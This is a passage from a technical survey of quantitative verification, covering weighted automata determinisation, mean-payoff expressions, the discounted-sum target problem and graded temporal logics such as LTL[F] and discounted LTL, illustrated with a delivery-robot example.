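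Finding such finite proofs was the hard part. In the two-count example, repeating the letter a widens the gap without limit. This can fail in other automata, because a low-weight run may replace a high-weight one. In another of their examples, the word bab²ab³ab⁴ab⁵a raises the weight of one state to 5. Repeating the last block, b⁵a, does not raise it further, and the next increase needs a longer block, b⁶a. No single repeated block therefore makes the gap grow forever.

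Almagor and colleagues solve this with "cactus letters". They choose one run as a baseline and measure all weights relative to it. They then take a word w that leads a set of states back into itself and whose minimum-weight cycles, even over several repetitions of w, have weight 0. If w is repeated many times, the minimum weight of a run from one state to another either stays bounded, because the run can use a cycle of weight 0, or grows without limit. The cactus letter for w stands for a very long repetition of w and keeps only the transitions whose weight stays bounded. Words that contain cactus letters can be repeated to form new cactus letters, and the name comes from this nesting.

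The finite proof is a word with a repeatable middle part. Some run can read the whole word, but none can once a cactus letter replaces the middle part. So only runs whose weight grows with each repetition can read the rest of the word. For instance, suppose we add to the two-count automaton a letter c that only the run counting a's can read. The word ac has a run. If we replace a by its cactus letter, only the run counting b's remains, since its weight stays at 0, and it cannot read c. So the words aⁿc give larger and larger gaps.

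Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2026) gave the first complexity bound in *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata*. They limit both the depth of nesting and the length of the words inside cactus letters, which makes the set of letters finite. From this they compute a number B such that any automaton with a B-gap witness has witnesses for all larger gaps. The algorithm then builds the deterministic automaton that discards every run more than B above the minimum, and tests whether it is equivalent to the original. If it is not, no deterministic equivalent exists.

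The bound is primitive recursive, so a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance. But it grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, so it is far too large to use. The best known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, so the true complexity may be much lower. In practice, we can try small values of B, because a successful equality test is conclusive for any B. Special cases can also be far easier. *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the Tropical Semiring* (2026), for example, cites a linear-time procedure for unambiguous automata over a one-letter alphabet.

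Determinizability is decidable, but some automata are not determinizable. The algorithm returns "no" for the two-count automaton because it has no deterministic equivalent. The result also does not make inclusion decidable in general, though it helps with a particular comparison if the automata have deterministic equivalents.

### Mean-payoff automaton expressions

For limit averages, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues instead start from deterministic automata and add the missing operations as syntax. A mean-payoff automaton expression is either a deterministic mean-payoff automaton or the maximum, minimum or sum of two expressions. The basic automata may use either the liminf or the limsup version of the average. Allowing both makes the class closed under complement, defined here as −L, because negating the weights turns one version into the other.

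For the robot, let D be the delivery rate and H the fraction of positions that are dry. The expression min(5D, H) has value 1 on trace A, 0.25 on trace B and 0.9 on trace C. C's value is high even though the robot returns to wet floor infinitely often, because only one position in ten is wet.

Expressions can also compute the lower of the delivery rates to the two wings, which no single limit-average automaton can. The expression is min(East, West), where East and West are one-state automata and the robot delivers to one wing at every step. To decide questions about this expression, Chatterjee and colleagues first work out which pairs of rates are possible. Always delivering to one wing gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and traces that eventually repeat give pairs on the line segment between these points. Other traces give lower pairs, such as (1/3, 1/3) for the doubling blocks described earlier and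 (0, 0) for blocks that grow fast enough.

For liminf automata whose joint graph is strongly connected, the possible vectors are those obtained by taking coordinate-by-coordinate minima of points in the convex hull of the cycle averages. Other cases reduce to this one. Here the vectors fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the lower rate takes every value from 0 to 1/2, and no threshold above 0 holds on every trace.

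Because the class is closed under sum and complement, the same method decides inclusion, and it even gives the largest difference between two expressions.

The original algorithm takes quadruple exponential time. It builds the product of all the automata, lists its simple cycles, constructs the set of possible vectors, and eliminates variables one at a time. *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression* (Velner, 2011) gives a polynomial-space algorithm and proves that emptiness, universality, inclusion and equivalence are all PSPACE-complete.

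Velner works with combinations of cycles. If the requirements are liminf averages, a single mixture of cycles must meet all the thresholds. For the two wings, the robot must split its time into shares p and 1 − p with p ≥ r₁ and 1 − p ≥ r₂, which is possible exactly when r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1. If the requirements are limsup averages, a separate cycle can meet each threshold, because the trace can stay on each cycle for longer and longer periods, so both wings can have rate 1.

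The basic automata must be deterministic, because the decision problems become undecidable again with nondeterministic ones. This restricts the specification more than the implementation. A nondeterministic implementation stays below an expression exactly when each of its runs does. If we treat its transitions as letters, each run becomes a separate trace and the implementation becomes deterministic, so the comparison is decidable.

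Determinism also limits what a specifier can express. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some nondeterministic mean-payoff automata have no equivalent expression. One of these is the three-state automaton that computes FG ¬w. The earlier argument about dry cycles extends to expressions. Once the automata in an expression have reached a strongly connected part of their joint graph that they cannot leave, one trace can stay on a dry cycle forever, while another can interrupt the cycle with a wet position infinitely often but ever more rarely. Only the first trace satisfies FG ¬w, but each automaton has the same average on both, so the expression gives them the same value. For a similar reason, no expression can compute GF d, so the robot's owner has to state the requirement of infinitely many deliveries separately from the averages.

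## Testing a discounted sum against a threshold

A discounted sum is both safe and co-safe, so an observer eventually knows whether its value is above or below a threshold t, unless the value is exactly t. These ties are behind many of the open questions about discounted-sum automata. The target discounted-sum problem asks whether a tie is possible: given a rational discount factor λ, finitely many rational weights and a rational target t, does some infinite sequence w of these weights satisfy

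w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + … = t?

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025; first published in 2015) traces the question to Jean-François Raskin and solves several cases. Nobody has found an algorithm that covers every case or proved that none exists.

### Numbers in base 1/λ

If there are only two weights, we can assume that they are 0 and 1. Given weights a < b, we subtract a from every weight and then divide by b − a. This lowers each sum by a/(1 − λ) and then divides it by b − a, so we do the same to the target t. The question is then whether we can write t in base 1/λ using only the digits 0 and 1. For λ = 1/10, we check the decimal expansion of t, which eventually repeats because t is rational, so we need to check only finitely many digits. For λ = 2/5, the base is 5/2, where the expansion of a rational number may never repeat.

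To search for the digits, we keep track of the gap, which is the discounted sum that the rest of the sequence still has to contribute:

g₀ = t, gᵢ₊₁ = (gᵢ − wᵢ)/λ.

With weights 0 and 1, the terms after the first n add up to between 0 and λⁿ/(1 − λ). Let the gap gₙ be t minus the sum of the first n terms, divided by λⁿ. A sequence has sum t exactly when every gap lies between 0 and 1/(1 − λ). If the sum is t, the remaining terms add up to λⁿgₙ, so the gap is within these limits. Conversely, if the gaps are bounded, λⁿgₙ goes to 0, so the sum is t.

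If λ ≥ 1/2, every target from 0 to 1/(1 − λ) has a solution. We choose weight 1 whenever the gap g is at least 1, and weight 0 otherwise. After weight 1, the new gap is (g − 1)/λ, which is at most 1/(1 − λ) if g is at most 1/(1 − λ). After weight 0, the new gap is below 1/λ, and 1/λ ≤ 1/(1 − λ) because λ ≥ 1/2.

If λ < 1/2, at most one weight can work at each step. For λ = 2/5 the upper limit is 5/3. A gap of at least 1 requires weight 1, since after a 0 the rest can contribute only 2/3. A gap of at most 2/3 requires weight 0. A gap strictly between 2/3 and 1 has no solution. Two targets behave quite differently:

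- **t = 25/21.** Weight 1 gives the gap (25/21 − 1) · 5/2 = 10/21, and weight 0 then gives 25/21 again. The sequence 1 0 1 0 … is therefore a solution.
- **t = 3/2.** The gaps are 3/2, 5/4, 5/8, 25/16, 45/32 and so on. After the forced weights 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, the gap is 6445/8192, or about 0.79, so there is no solution.

For t = 3/2 the denominator doubles at every step, so no gap can repeat. The search ended only because a gap happened to fall between 2/3 and 1. Otherwise the sequence would have been a solution, but the search would have run forever without confirming it. The method can therefore confirm that no solution exists, and it can confirm any solution that eventually repeats, but it cannot confirm one that never repeats. According to Boker and Henzinger, nobody knows whether any rational target has such a solution, even for λ = 2/5.

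This difficulty disappears if λ = 1/n for a whole number n. The recurrence is then gᵢ₊₁ = n(gᵢ − wᵢ), so if t = a/b and the weights are integers, every gap is a multiple of 1/b. Only finitely many such multiples lie within the limits, so the sequence of gaps must eventually repeat a value or leave the limits. Boker and Henzinger show that this case needs only polynomial space, for any finite set of weights.

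Extra weights can also make the problem easier. With weights 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 2/5, every target from 0 to 10/3 has a solution. For integer weights from 0 to M, every target in the range has a solution exactly when neighbouring weights differ by at most Mλ/(1 − λ). When some differ by more, the search may still have several weights to choose from at a step, so it can branch. Boker and Henzinger can decide for every rational λ whether a finite or eventually repeating solution exists. Only the case of infinite sequences that never become repeating remains open.

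### Comparator and categorizer automata

A comparator automaton is a deterministic Büchi automaton that accepts a trace if the trace's discounted sum stands in a given relation, such as ≥ or <, to a fixed threshold. Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi introduced these automata. The automaton's states can store the gap between the sum so far and the threshold.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each delivery, λ = 1/2, and the threshold is 1/15. This is the score of a robot that delivers at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on. The remaining deliveries can contribute at most 2, so a gap above 2 means that the score will be below the threshold, and a negative gap means that it will be above. Only five other gaps occur:

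| Gap | Next, without a delivery | Next, with a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 2/15 | above |
| 2/15 | 4/15 | above |
| 4/15 | 8/15 | above |
| 8/15 | 16/15 | above |
| 16/15 | below | 2/15 |

On trace A, the gap reaches 16/15 before the delivery at position 4 and falls back to 2/15 after it. The gap reaches 16/15 again before position 8, but there is no delivery there, so the automaton moves to "below". On trace B, the automaton moves to "below" at position 4. If a robot delivers at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, the automaton stays among the numbered gaps forever. To test "at least 1/15", we accept every run that never enters "below". To test "more than 1/15", we accept only runs that enter "above".

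Bansal and co-authors proved that comparator automata exist for every rational threshold exactly when 1/λ is an integer, as Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues recount in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026). It is still open which thresholds work for other discount factors. The threshold t = 3/2 fails for λ = 2/3 with weights 0 and 1. Since λ ≥ 1/2, some sequence of weights has discounted sum exactly 3/2. But the remaining gap to 3/2, divided by λ at each step, has denominators 2, 4, 8 and so on, so no such sequence eventually repeats. A Büchi automaton that accepts at least one trace also accepts one that eventually repeats, so none can accept exactly the traces with sum 3/2.

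A categorizer automaton is a single deterministic automaton that handles several thresholds at once by determining which of n intervals, or bins, contains the discounted sum. Running one comparator per threshold side by side would also work, but the number of states would grow exponentially with n. To avoid this growth, Bertrand and colleagues use the fact that the gaps for two thresholds s and t differ by (s − t)/λⁱ after i steps. For the thresholds 1/15 and 1/3 with λ = 1/2, the difference is 4/15 at the start and 32/15 after three steps. The two gaps cannot then both lie between 0 and 2, so at most one threshold is still undecided.

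From that point, the automaton needs to store only the undecided threshold and its gap. During the short initial phase, it stores one gap and the number of steps read, from which it can recover the others. If the weights are integers between −μ and μ and no threshold has a denominator above q, the number of states is

O(nμq(1 + log(μq))),

with the logarithm to base 1/λ.

This makes it possible to optimise an MDP whose payoff has a jump. Suppose a hospital pays a bonus only if the robot's score is at least 1/15. When the gap is 16/15, the robot loses the bonus unless it delivers now, but at 2/15 it can wait three more steps. The best action depends on the gap as well as on the robot's location. If the utility is constant on each bin, the expected utility is the sum of each bin's utility times the probability of ending in that bin. In the product of the MDP and the categorizer, each of these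 probabilities is the probability of satisfying a Büchi condition, and known algorithms can maximise their weighted sum. Bertrand and colleagues thus obtain an optimal policy with finite memory. For utilities that have bounded slope between finitely many jumps, they divide the bins further and get within any chosen ε of the optimum.

The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in the values of the rewards and denominators rather than in their number of digits. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for λ = 1/2 and three bins. The proof uses a puzzle in which the agent chooses whether to include some numbers in a sum, fair coin flips determine whether others are included, and the total must equal T with certainty. Multiplying the reward at step i by 2ⁱ cancels the discounting.

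### Comparing discounted-sum automata

The target problem can be expressed as a question about an automaton. Let λ = 2/3, and take a two-state automaton in which each run stays in the state where it starts. In one state, a delivery has weight 1/2 and any other position has weight −1/2. In the other state, the signs are swapped. If S is the discounted number of deliveries, the two runs have values S − 3/2 and 3/2 − S, and the trace takes the larger value, |S − 3/2|. Every trace therefore has a positive value exactly when S can never be 3/2. Similar automata exist for every λ and t, so an algorithm that decides whether all traces have a value strictly above a threshold would also solve the target problem for two weights. Conversely, if no sequence of an automaton's weights has discounted sum t, Boker and Henzinger show how to decide whether all its traces lie above t, because every search for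 the target then ends after a bounded number of steps.

The same automaton has no deterministic equivalent. On a trace with S = 3/2, no gap repeats. After n steps, the continuations that give the trace the lowest possible value, 0, are those with discounted sum gₙ. The state of a deterministic automaton determines which continuations have the lowest value, so an equivalent one would need a different state for each gap, and therefore infinitely many states.

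Discounted-sum automata with an integral discount factor λ can always be determinized. As with min-plus automata, the deterministic automaton stores how far each run is behind the best one, here scaled by λⁿ after n steps. If the weights are integers, so are these differences, and only finitely many are small enough for a run to catch up. *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2025) credits this result to a 2014 paper by Boker and Henzinger, which also shows that these automata are closed under minimum and maximum. A specifier with an integral λ can therefore use the minimum as "and", although discounted-sum automata in general are not closed under it.

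The construction requires every state to have a transition for every letter. Suppose reading a has weight 1 in one state and 0 in another, all other weights are 0, and only the second state can read c. After n a's, the trace has value at least 1 if no c follows and value 0 if it continues with c. A deterministic automaton cannot produce this difference for large n, because later weights are discounted too heavily to make it up. Almagor and Dafni proved in 2024 that, for integer discount factors, it is decidable whether such an incomplete automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

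For automata in which every state can read every letter, the inclusion problem L₁ ≤ L₂ has the following status:

| Discount factors | Is inclusion decidable? |
|---|---|
| One integral factor per automaton, equal or different | yes |
| One rational factor per automaton, L₂ deterministic | yes |
| The same non-integral factor, both nondeterministic | open |
| Several factors in one automaton, even if all are integral | no |
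| Several integral factors, fixed by the part of the trace already read | yes, if both automata follow the same rule |

*On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) settled the case of two different integral factors. After enough steps, the smallest loss from a suboptimal transition in the automaton that discounts more slowly, say by 1/2 per step against 1/3, outweighs everything the other automaton can still contribute. If that contribution could initially be ten times the smallest loss, six steps are enough, because (2/3)⁶ < 1/10. The algorithm examines all runs up to that point. After that, it allows only optimal transitions in the slower-discounting automaton and chooses among them the best continuation for the other.

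Inclusion is undecidable if discount factors can vary within one automaton. Boker and Hefetz count events despite the discounting by giving each transition with factor λᵢ the weight 1 − λᵢ. The total after m steps is then 1 − λ₁λ₂…λₘ, which doesn't depend on the order of the factors. If one automaton uses 1/5 for every increase of a counter and 1/4 for every decrease, and another swaps these factors, their totals are equal exactly when there are as many increases as decreases. This gives an undecidability proof using counter machines, like the one for min-plus automata.

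The last row of the table covers discount factors that depend on the current letter or on the time, such as an interest rate that changes every month. All runs on a given trace have the same factor at each position, so runs cannot use different factors to simulate counters.

### Hitting a target at random

In a further paper, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) ask how likely a trace is to hit t, rather than whether it can. If a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) generates the weights, they can compute this probability in pseudo-polynomial time for every rational λ, even though the original problem is still open.

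This is because sequences with infinitely many different gaps, which make the original problem difficult, have total probability 0. A finite chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which every state can reach every other. From a given state in such a set, either all paths have the same discounted sum, or each particular sum has probability 0. If all paths from each state have the same sum, there are no more different gaps than states. A finite automaton can recognise the remaining sequences. For λ = 0.99, weights 0 and 1, and an integer target, it needs to track at most 9,901 different gaps.

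Bertrand and colleagues also use the probability of a tie to approximate, to any precision, the probability that the sum exceeds a threshold t. They stop after n steps and count the paths that are already certain to end above or below t. Paths that tie with t always remain undecided. Suppose that t is 1/15 and that, with probability 1/2, the robot adopts the schedule 4, 8, 12 and so on from the comparator example. Its score is then exactly 1/15, so this half of the probability remains undecided for every n. Bertrand and colleagues compute the probability of a tie separately and subtract it, so the undecided part shrinks to 0 as n grows. They leave open how long this takes and whether an exact computation is possible.

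The difficulty returns in an MDP, because a policy can follow a sequence that never repeats. Take one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, and let λ = 2/3 and t = 3/2. A policy that tracks the exact gap can hit the target with probability 1 by choosing 1 whenever the gap is at least 1. It needs infinite memory because the gaps never repeat. Bertrand and colleagues show that every finite-memory policy, even a randomised one, hits the target with probability 0. In general, they can compute the best probability for finite-memory policies, but computing the best probability over all policies would solve the target problem.

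### Guarantees with a discount factor of 0.99

The exact constructions for discount factors where 1/λ is an integer do not generally apply to λ = 0.99, since 1/λ is then 100/99. The largest discount factor that qualifies is 1/2, which gives an event at step 10 less than a thousandth of the weight of one at step 0. With λ = 0.99, the later event keeps about 90 per cent of that weight.

A designer can still easily check the strongest guarantee, that every possible trace has value at least t, if the labels determine the weights. An algorithm finds the lowest value of any run in polynomial time, and the designer compares it with t. The check also works when the two are equal, because some run attains the lowest value. For every rational discount factor, the designer can also check that a nondeterministic implementation stays below a deterministic specification. Both checks become harder if the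 specification is nondeterministic.

If the requirement is "value at least t with probability at least 0.95" and the controller is fixed and has finite memory, the method for Markov chains can approximate the probability closely enough to show whether the requirement is met, unless the true probability is exactly 0.95. Finding the controller that maximises the probability is harder. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 688 steps adds less than 0.1 to a score whose maximum is 100, so those steps are enough to tell whether a trace reaches t if its value is more than 0.1 from t. Percentile queries allow a similar margin. An approximation gives no guarantee for the traces closest to t, which matters if being just below t has serious consequences.

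A large λ also doesn't rule out hard instances of the target problem. If the robot can deliver at any step, every score from 0 to 100 is possible. If it can deliver only at every 69th step, the effective discount factor between opportunities is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.4998. Because this is just below 1/2, some scores between the lowest and highest are no longer possible, and the general method may never confirm that a particular score is possible.

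## LTL with quality operators and averages

Weighted automata have numbers on their transitions, which makes many comparisons undecidable. The logic LTL[F] has numbers in the formula instead, and ordinary automata are enough to analyse it. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) defines LTL[F] by replacing the Boolean connectives of LTL with functions on [0,1]. The specifier chooses the set F of functions, and each choice gives a different logic.

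### Syntax and values

A formula is true, false, a label p, Xφ, φ U ψ, or f(φ₁, …, φₖ) for a function f in F. Its satisfaction value on a trace x is a number from 0 to 1. If xⁱ is the part of x from position i onward, the values are:

| Formula | Value on x |
|---|---|
| p | 1 if p holds at position 0, otherwise 0 |
| f(φ₁, …, φₖ) | f applied to the values of φ₁, …, φₖ on x |
| Xφ | the value of φ on x¹ |
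| φ U ψ | the supremum, over i ≥ 0, of the minimum of ψ on xⁱ and φ on x⁰, …, xⁱ⁻¹ |
| Fφ | the supremum of φ on xⁱ over i ≥ 0 |
| Gφ | the infimum of φ on xⁱ over i ≥ 0 |

"Not x" has the value 1 − x, "x and y" has the value min(x, y), "x or y" has the value max(x, y), and the implication x → y has the value max(1 − x, y). With these functions alone, every value is 0 or 1 and the logic is plain LTL. Values between 0 and 1 come from further functions, mainly scaling by a constant, ∇_λ x = λx, and the weighted average, x ⊕_λ y = λx + (1 − λ)y.

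Suppose people can request a pickup from the delivery robot (label r) and the robot confirms it (label g). A confirmation is worth 1 if it comes at once, 0.6 at the next step, and nothing later:

φ = G(r → (g ∨ ∇_0.6 X g)).

Take two traces that repeat every four positions, with requests at positions 0 and 2 of each round. On trace P, the robot confirms at 0 and 3, and on trace Q at 1 and 3. The part of φ inside the G has these values:

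| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Value of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace P | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Trace Q | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Q is late every time and P only every second time, but they tie because G takes the lowest value. A single unanswered request among a million would lower the value to 0. A trace without any requests gets 1, because every implication holds trivially. Almagor and colleagues penalise this last case by adding the conjunct ¬∇_0.75 G ¬r, which limits the value to 0.25 if no request ever comes.

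### Fallbacks and their constants

A single LTL[F] formula can hold a whole list of fallbacks. Let Dₖ be the LTL formula "there is a delivery now or within the next k − 1 steps". The robot's owner could write

G(D₅ ∨ ∇_0.5 D₂₀) ∧ (G ¬w ∨ ∇_0.6 FG ¬w).

The first part gives 1 if there is a delivery in every five steps and 0.5 if there is one in every twenty. The second gives 1 if the floor is never wet and 0.6 if it is wet only finitely often.

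| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dry floor | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole formula | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

A now comes first, ahead of B, the only trace that satisfied the owner's original formula. If we lower the constant 0.6 to 0.4, B comes first again. If we replace the minimum with an equal-weight average, C gets 0.5 even though it keeps returning to wet floor forever. The logic doesn't determine these choices, so Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, in *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, generate the constants from sample traces that someone has already assigned values.

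Scaling can also raise the value of a failure. The "necessity" operator λx + (1 − λ) leaves 1 unchanged and raises 0 to 1 − λ. Almagor and colleagues use it for a vending machine that must always have coffee or tea and should preferably have both. With λ = 0.75, a machine that always has just one of them gets 0.25, and a machine that ever runs out of both at the same time gets 0. Their "confidence" operator, λx + (1 − λ)/2, moves both 0 and 1 towards 1/2.

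The confidence operator can give a positive score even to a request that gets no grant. In one example from Almagor and colleagues, a request scores 1 for a single immediate grant, 7/8 for a single grant one step later, 3/4 for two grants in a row, and 1/4 for no grant. The 1/4 arises because the operator turns the 0 of an unmet alternative into a positive number. They justify this as credit for using grants sparingly. For a specifier who considers an unanswered request a complete failure, ∇ is the better choice.

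### From graded formulas to ordinary automata

A formula φ with n nodes in its syntax tree can take at most 2ⁿ different values. A label has two possible values. X adds no new values, and neither does U, because the maximum or minimum of finitely many values is one of those values. Only the functions in F create new values, and a function has at most one output for each combination of inputs. Since φ takes finitely many values, the suprema and infima in the definition are maxima and minima.

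The number of values can indeed be exponential. If ⊕ is the equal-weight average, the formula p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ …)) gives weight 1/2 to the first label, 1/4 to the second and so on. The labels act like binary digits, so eleven of them give more than a thousand values.

For any set V of values, Almagor and colleagues construct a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which φ has a value in V. Each state assigns a value to every subformula, and each run is a guess at how these values develop. The automaton checks the guess as follows:

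- **Within a state,** the value of f(ψ₁, …, ψₖ) must be f of the values of its parts.
- **On reading a position,** the guessed values of the labels must match the labels that hold there.
- **Between states,** the value of Xψ must be the value of ψ in the next state. The value of ψ₁ U ψ₂ must be the maximum of ψ₂ now and min(ψ₁ now, ψ₁ U ψ₂ in the next state).
- **In the long run,** for each subformula ψ₁ U ψ₂, its value must equal that of ψ₂ infinitely often.

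The last condition rules out runs in which the value guessed for a formula such as F d is never reached. On a trace without deliveries, a run could guess the value 1 for F d at every position. This passes the check between states, since max(0, min(1, 1)) = 1, but it violates the last condition because the value of d is always 0.

The set V determines only the initial states, which are those that give φ a value in V. With at most n subformulas and 2ⁿ values, the automaton has at most 2^(n²) states. The usual automaton for an LTL formula is also exponential, so the added values don't change the complexity class. Finding the lowest value of φ on any trace of a system is PSPACE-complete, as model checking is for LTL. An algorithm can try the possible values one at a time, reusing the same memory. Synthesis, which here means constructing a system with the highest possible worst-case value, is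 2EXPTIME-complete in both logics. These results assume that the functions in F are no harder to compute than the LTL problem.

The same method gives the largest difference between the values of two formulas, a comparison that is undecidable for many weighted automata. The formula φ₁ ⊕_0.5 ¬φ₂ has the value (φ₁ − φ₂)/2 + 1/2, so doubling its highest value and subtracting 1 gives the largest difference.

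For any fixed threshold, some LTL formula holds exactly when the graded formula's value reaches that threshold. In the pickup example, φ is at least 0.6 exactly when G(r → (g ∨ X g)) holds, and it is 1 exactly when G(r → g) holds. LTL[F] therefore cannot separate two traces that agree on every LTL formula, but it saves the specifier from writing a separate formula for each grade. With only the usual connectives and scaling operators, the LTL translation of "value at least c" stays short, because ∇_λ ψ ≥ c means ψ ≥ c/λ. With arbitrary functions, the length of some translations necessarily grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the original.

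### Guaranteed and expected quality

Synthesis for the worst case can give a low value on account of a situation that almost never happens. Almagor and Kupferman illustrate this with two requirements on a system that answers requests:

- G(r → (g ⊕_2/3 X g)): each request should get a grant at once, worth 2/3, and another at the next step, worth 1/3.
- FG ¬r → G ¬(g ∧ X g): if requests eventually stop, there must never be two grants in a row.

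The system cannot predict whether requests will stop, so against a hostile environment it must never issue two grants in a row. This limits the value of the first requirement to 2/3. If two requests can arrive in a row, the limit is 1/3, since the system cannot grant both at once. But if each step brings a request with some fixed positive probability, independently of the others, requests stop with probability 0. A system that always grants twice then has expected value 1.

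To maximise the expected value, Almagor and Kupferman translate the formula into deterministic parity automata, one for each possible value, and combine them with the random inputs into an MDP. Roughly, states where the system can stay forever and secure the value v with probability 1 get the reward v. The best long-run average reward is then the best expected satisfaction value. Some finite-state system always attains it, and finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis.

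Designers often know something about the environment, such as that a door will open again after it closes. Almagor and Kupferman let designers state such knowledge as an LTL assumption and maximise the expected value over only the traces that satisfy it. This is a conditional expectation, so the usual linear methods for MDPs do not apply directly. Their solution adds transitions that redistribute the probability of the traces that violate the assumption, and the complexity class stays the same.

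Other work changes the type of system or the fragment of the logic. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) treats programs that terminate. *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and colleagues, 2018) starts from GR(1), a fragment of LTL with an efficient synthesis algorithm. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to several agents with their own strategies. It gives a model-checking algorithm for SL[F], a logic that can measure how stable a combination of strategies is.

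### Averaging along time

The operator ⊕ averages the values of two subformulas at one moment. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) point out that this differs from averaging one subformula over many moments. An LTL[F] formula can average over a fixed number of steps by nesting X, but it cannot express the robot's delivery rate, which takes infinitely many values.

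*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) adds two operators for averages over time. The first, G̃ψ, is the long-run average of ψ, defined with a liminf as in the limit-average automata. Thus G̃ d is the robot's delivery rate. Replacing G with G̃ in the pickup formula gives trace P a value of 0.9 and trace Q a value of 0.8, so the two traces no longer tie.

These numbers are higher than the average value of a confirmation, which is only 0.8 on P and 0.6 on Q, because positions without a request count as 1. If requests come at one position in a hundred and the robot ignores them all, the value is still 0.99. Bouyer and colleagues use a formula of this form for the quality of a mobile-phone server. It averages over all positions, although they describe it as an average over all requests.

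The second operator is the average-until, written ψ₁ Ũ ψ₂. Ordinary until takes the lowest value of ψ₁ before the chosen position, whereas average-until takes the mean:

ψ₁ Ũ ψ₂ = sup over i of min(ψ₂ at i, average of ψ₁ over positions 0 to i − 1).

For i = 0, there are no earlier positions, so the term is the value of ψ₂. The formula ¬w U d is false on A. For ¬w Ũ d, the delivery at position 4 gives 3/4, since three of the four earlier positions are dry. The delivery at position 9 gives 8/9, the one at 14 gives 13/14, and so on. The supremum is 1, although no delivery attains it, so A gets the same value as B and C. A specifier who meant the first delivery would get the wrong answer, because the operator takes the supremum over all deliveries.

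### Why averages make the logic undecidable

Bouyer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether some trace of a given system has a value of at least 1/2. The same holds for the other comparisons with 1/2, and they say that the proofs adapt to any rational number strictly between 0 and 1.

As with min-plus automata, the proof uses counter machines, and it relies on using averages to compare two counts. Suppose a trace begins with n a's, then m b's, and then an end marker e. Up to the marker, the average of a is n/(n + m) and the average of b is m/(n + m). The smaller of the two is 1/2 if n = m and less otherwise. For example, three a's and four b's give 3/7. A conjunction of average-untils can therefore check that a counter has the same value before and after a command, and small adjustments handle commands that change it by 1.

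The supremum causes a complication here too, because a more favourable stretch of the trace can hide an error if the same marker occurs again later. The formula therefore also requires the machine to halt, after which the trace repeats one special label forever. Later positions then cannot hide an error in the last step, and working backwards from there exposes errors in earlier steps. A correct halting record gets exactly 1/2, an incorrect one gets less, and a record that never halts gets 0.

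Bouyer and colleagues define the value of a system as the supremum over its traces, so a system can have value 1/2 even if no trace does. If a counter is off by 1 when it should be 1000, the average is 1000/2001, or about 0.4998. Records with ever larger counters can get as close to 1/2 as we like, even if the machine never halts.

For this case they use a self-reference argument. They show that if incorrect records approach 1/2 but no record attains it, the machine's true computation runs forever. Now suppose that an algorithm could decide whether a system has value 1/2. We could then write a program that takes another program as input, applies the algorithm to the system for "this program accepts its own text", and rejects if the value is 1/2 and accepts otherwise. Run this program on its own text:

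- **If it accepts,** the correct record has value 1/2, so the program should have rejected.
- **If it rejects,** the system has value 1/2 but no record attains it, so the program should run forever. But it has just halted.

Both cases are impossible, so there is no such algorithm.

Bouyer and colleagues also state that approximating the value is undecidable. Their approximation problem is to decide whether the value lies strictly between c − ε and c + ε, so an algorithm would still have to distinguish a value of exactly 1/2 from one just above it. Their proof relies on this distinction and does not by itself rule out an algorithm that returns some number within ε of the true value. Adding ⊕ to a related logic, LTL with discounted operators, makes exact threshold questions undecidable, but Nakagawa and Hasuo can still find a trace whose value is within any chosen ε of the best, and they have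 built a prototype.

### Averages that stay decidable

*Averaging in LTL* contains no decidable fragment, though it suggests two candidates: discounting the right-hand side of the average-until, and asking only whether a value is 0 or 1. A more restricted use of averages is decidable. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, add Boolean assertions such as LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c to LTL, where v is a numeric or Boolean variable of the system. Model checking remains decidable. For instance, the formula

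FG ¬w ∧ LimInfAvg(d) ≥ 0.1

holds on A but fails on B, which delivers too rarely, and on C, where wet floor keeps recurring.

These assertions cannot compare counters, because finite prefixes do not affect a limit average. Each assertion has the same truth value at every position of a trace, so we can move it outside any temporal operator and check it separately. Assertions about the average up to the current position lack this property, and adding them to LTL makes model checking undecidable. With limit-average assertions model checking is decidable, but the average no longer provides a grade, because the assertion only tests it against the threshold c.

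## Discounted LTL

With LTL[F], a specifier can give a confirmation at the next step a lower value than an immediate one, but each further grade of delay needs its own subformula. Discounted LTL has operators whose value falls with every additional step, however long the delay. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced it in *Discounting in LTL*.

A discounting function η is a strictly decreasing function from positions to [0,1] that tends to 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1). The discounted until, φ U_η ψ, has the value

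sup over i ≥ 0 of min(η(i) · ψ at i, η(j) · φ at j for all j < i).

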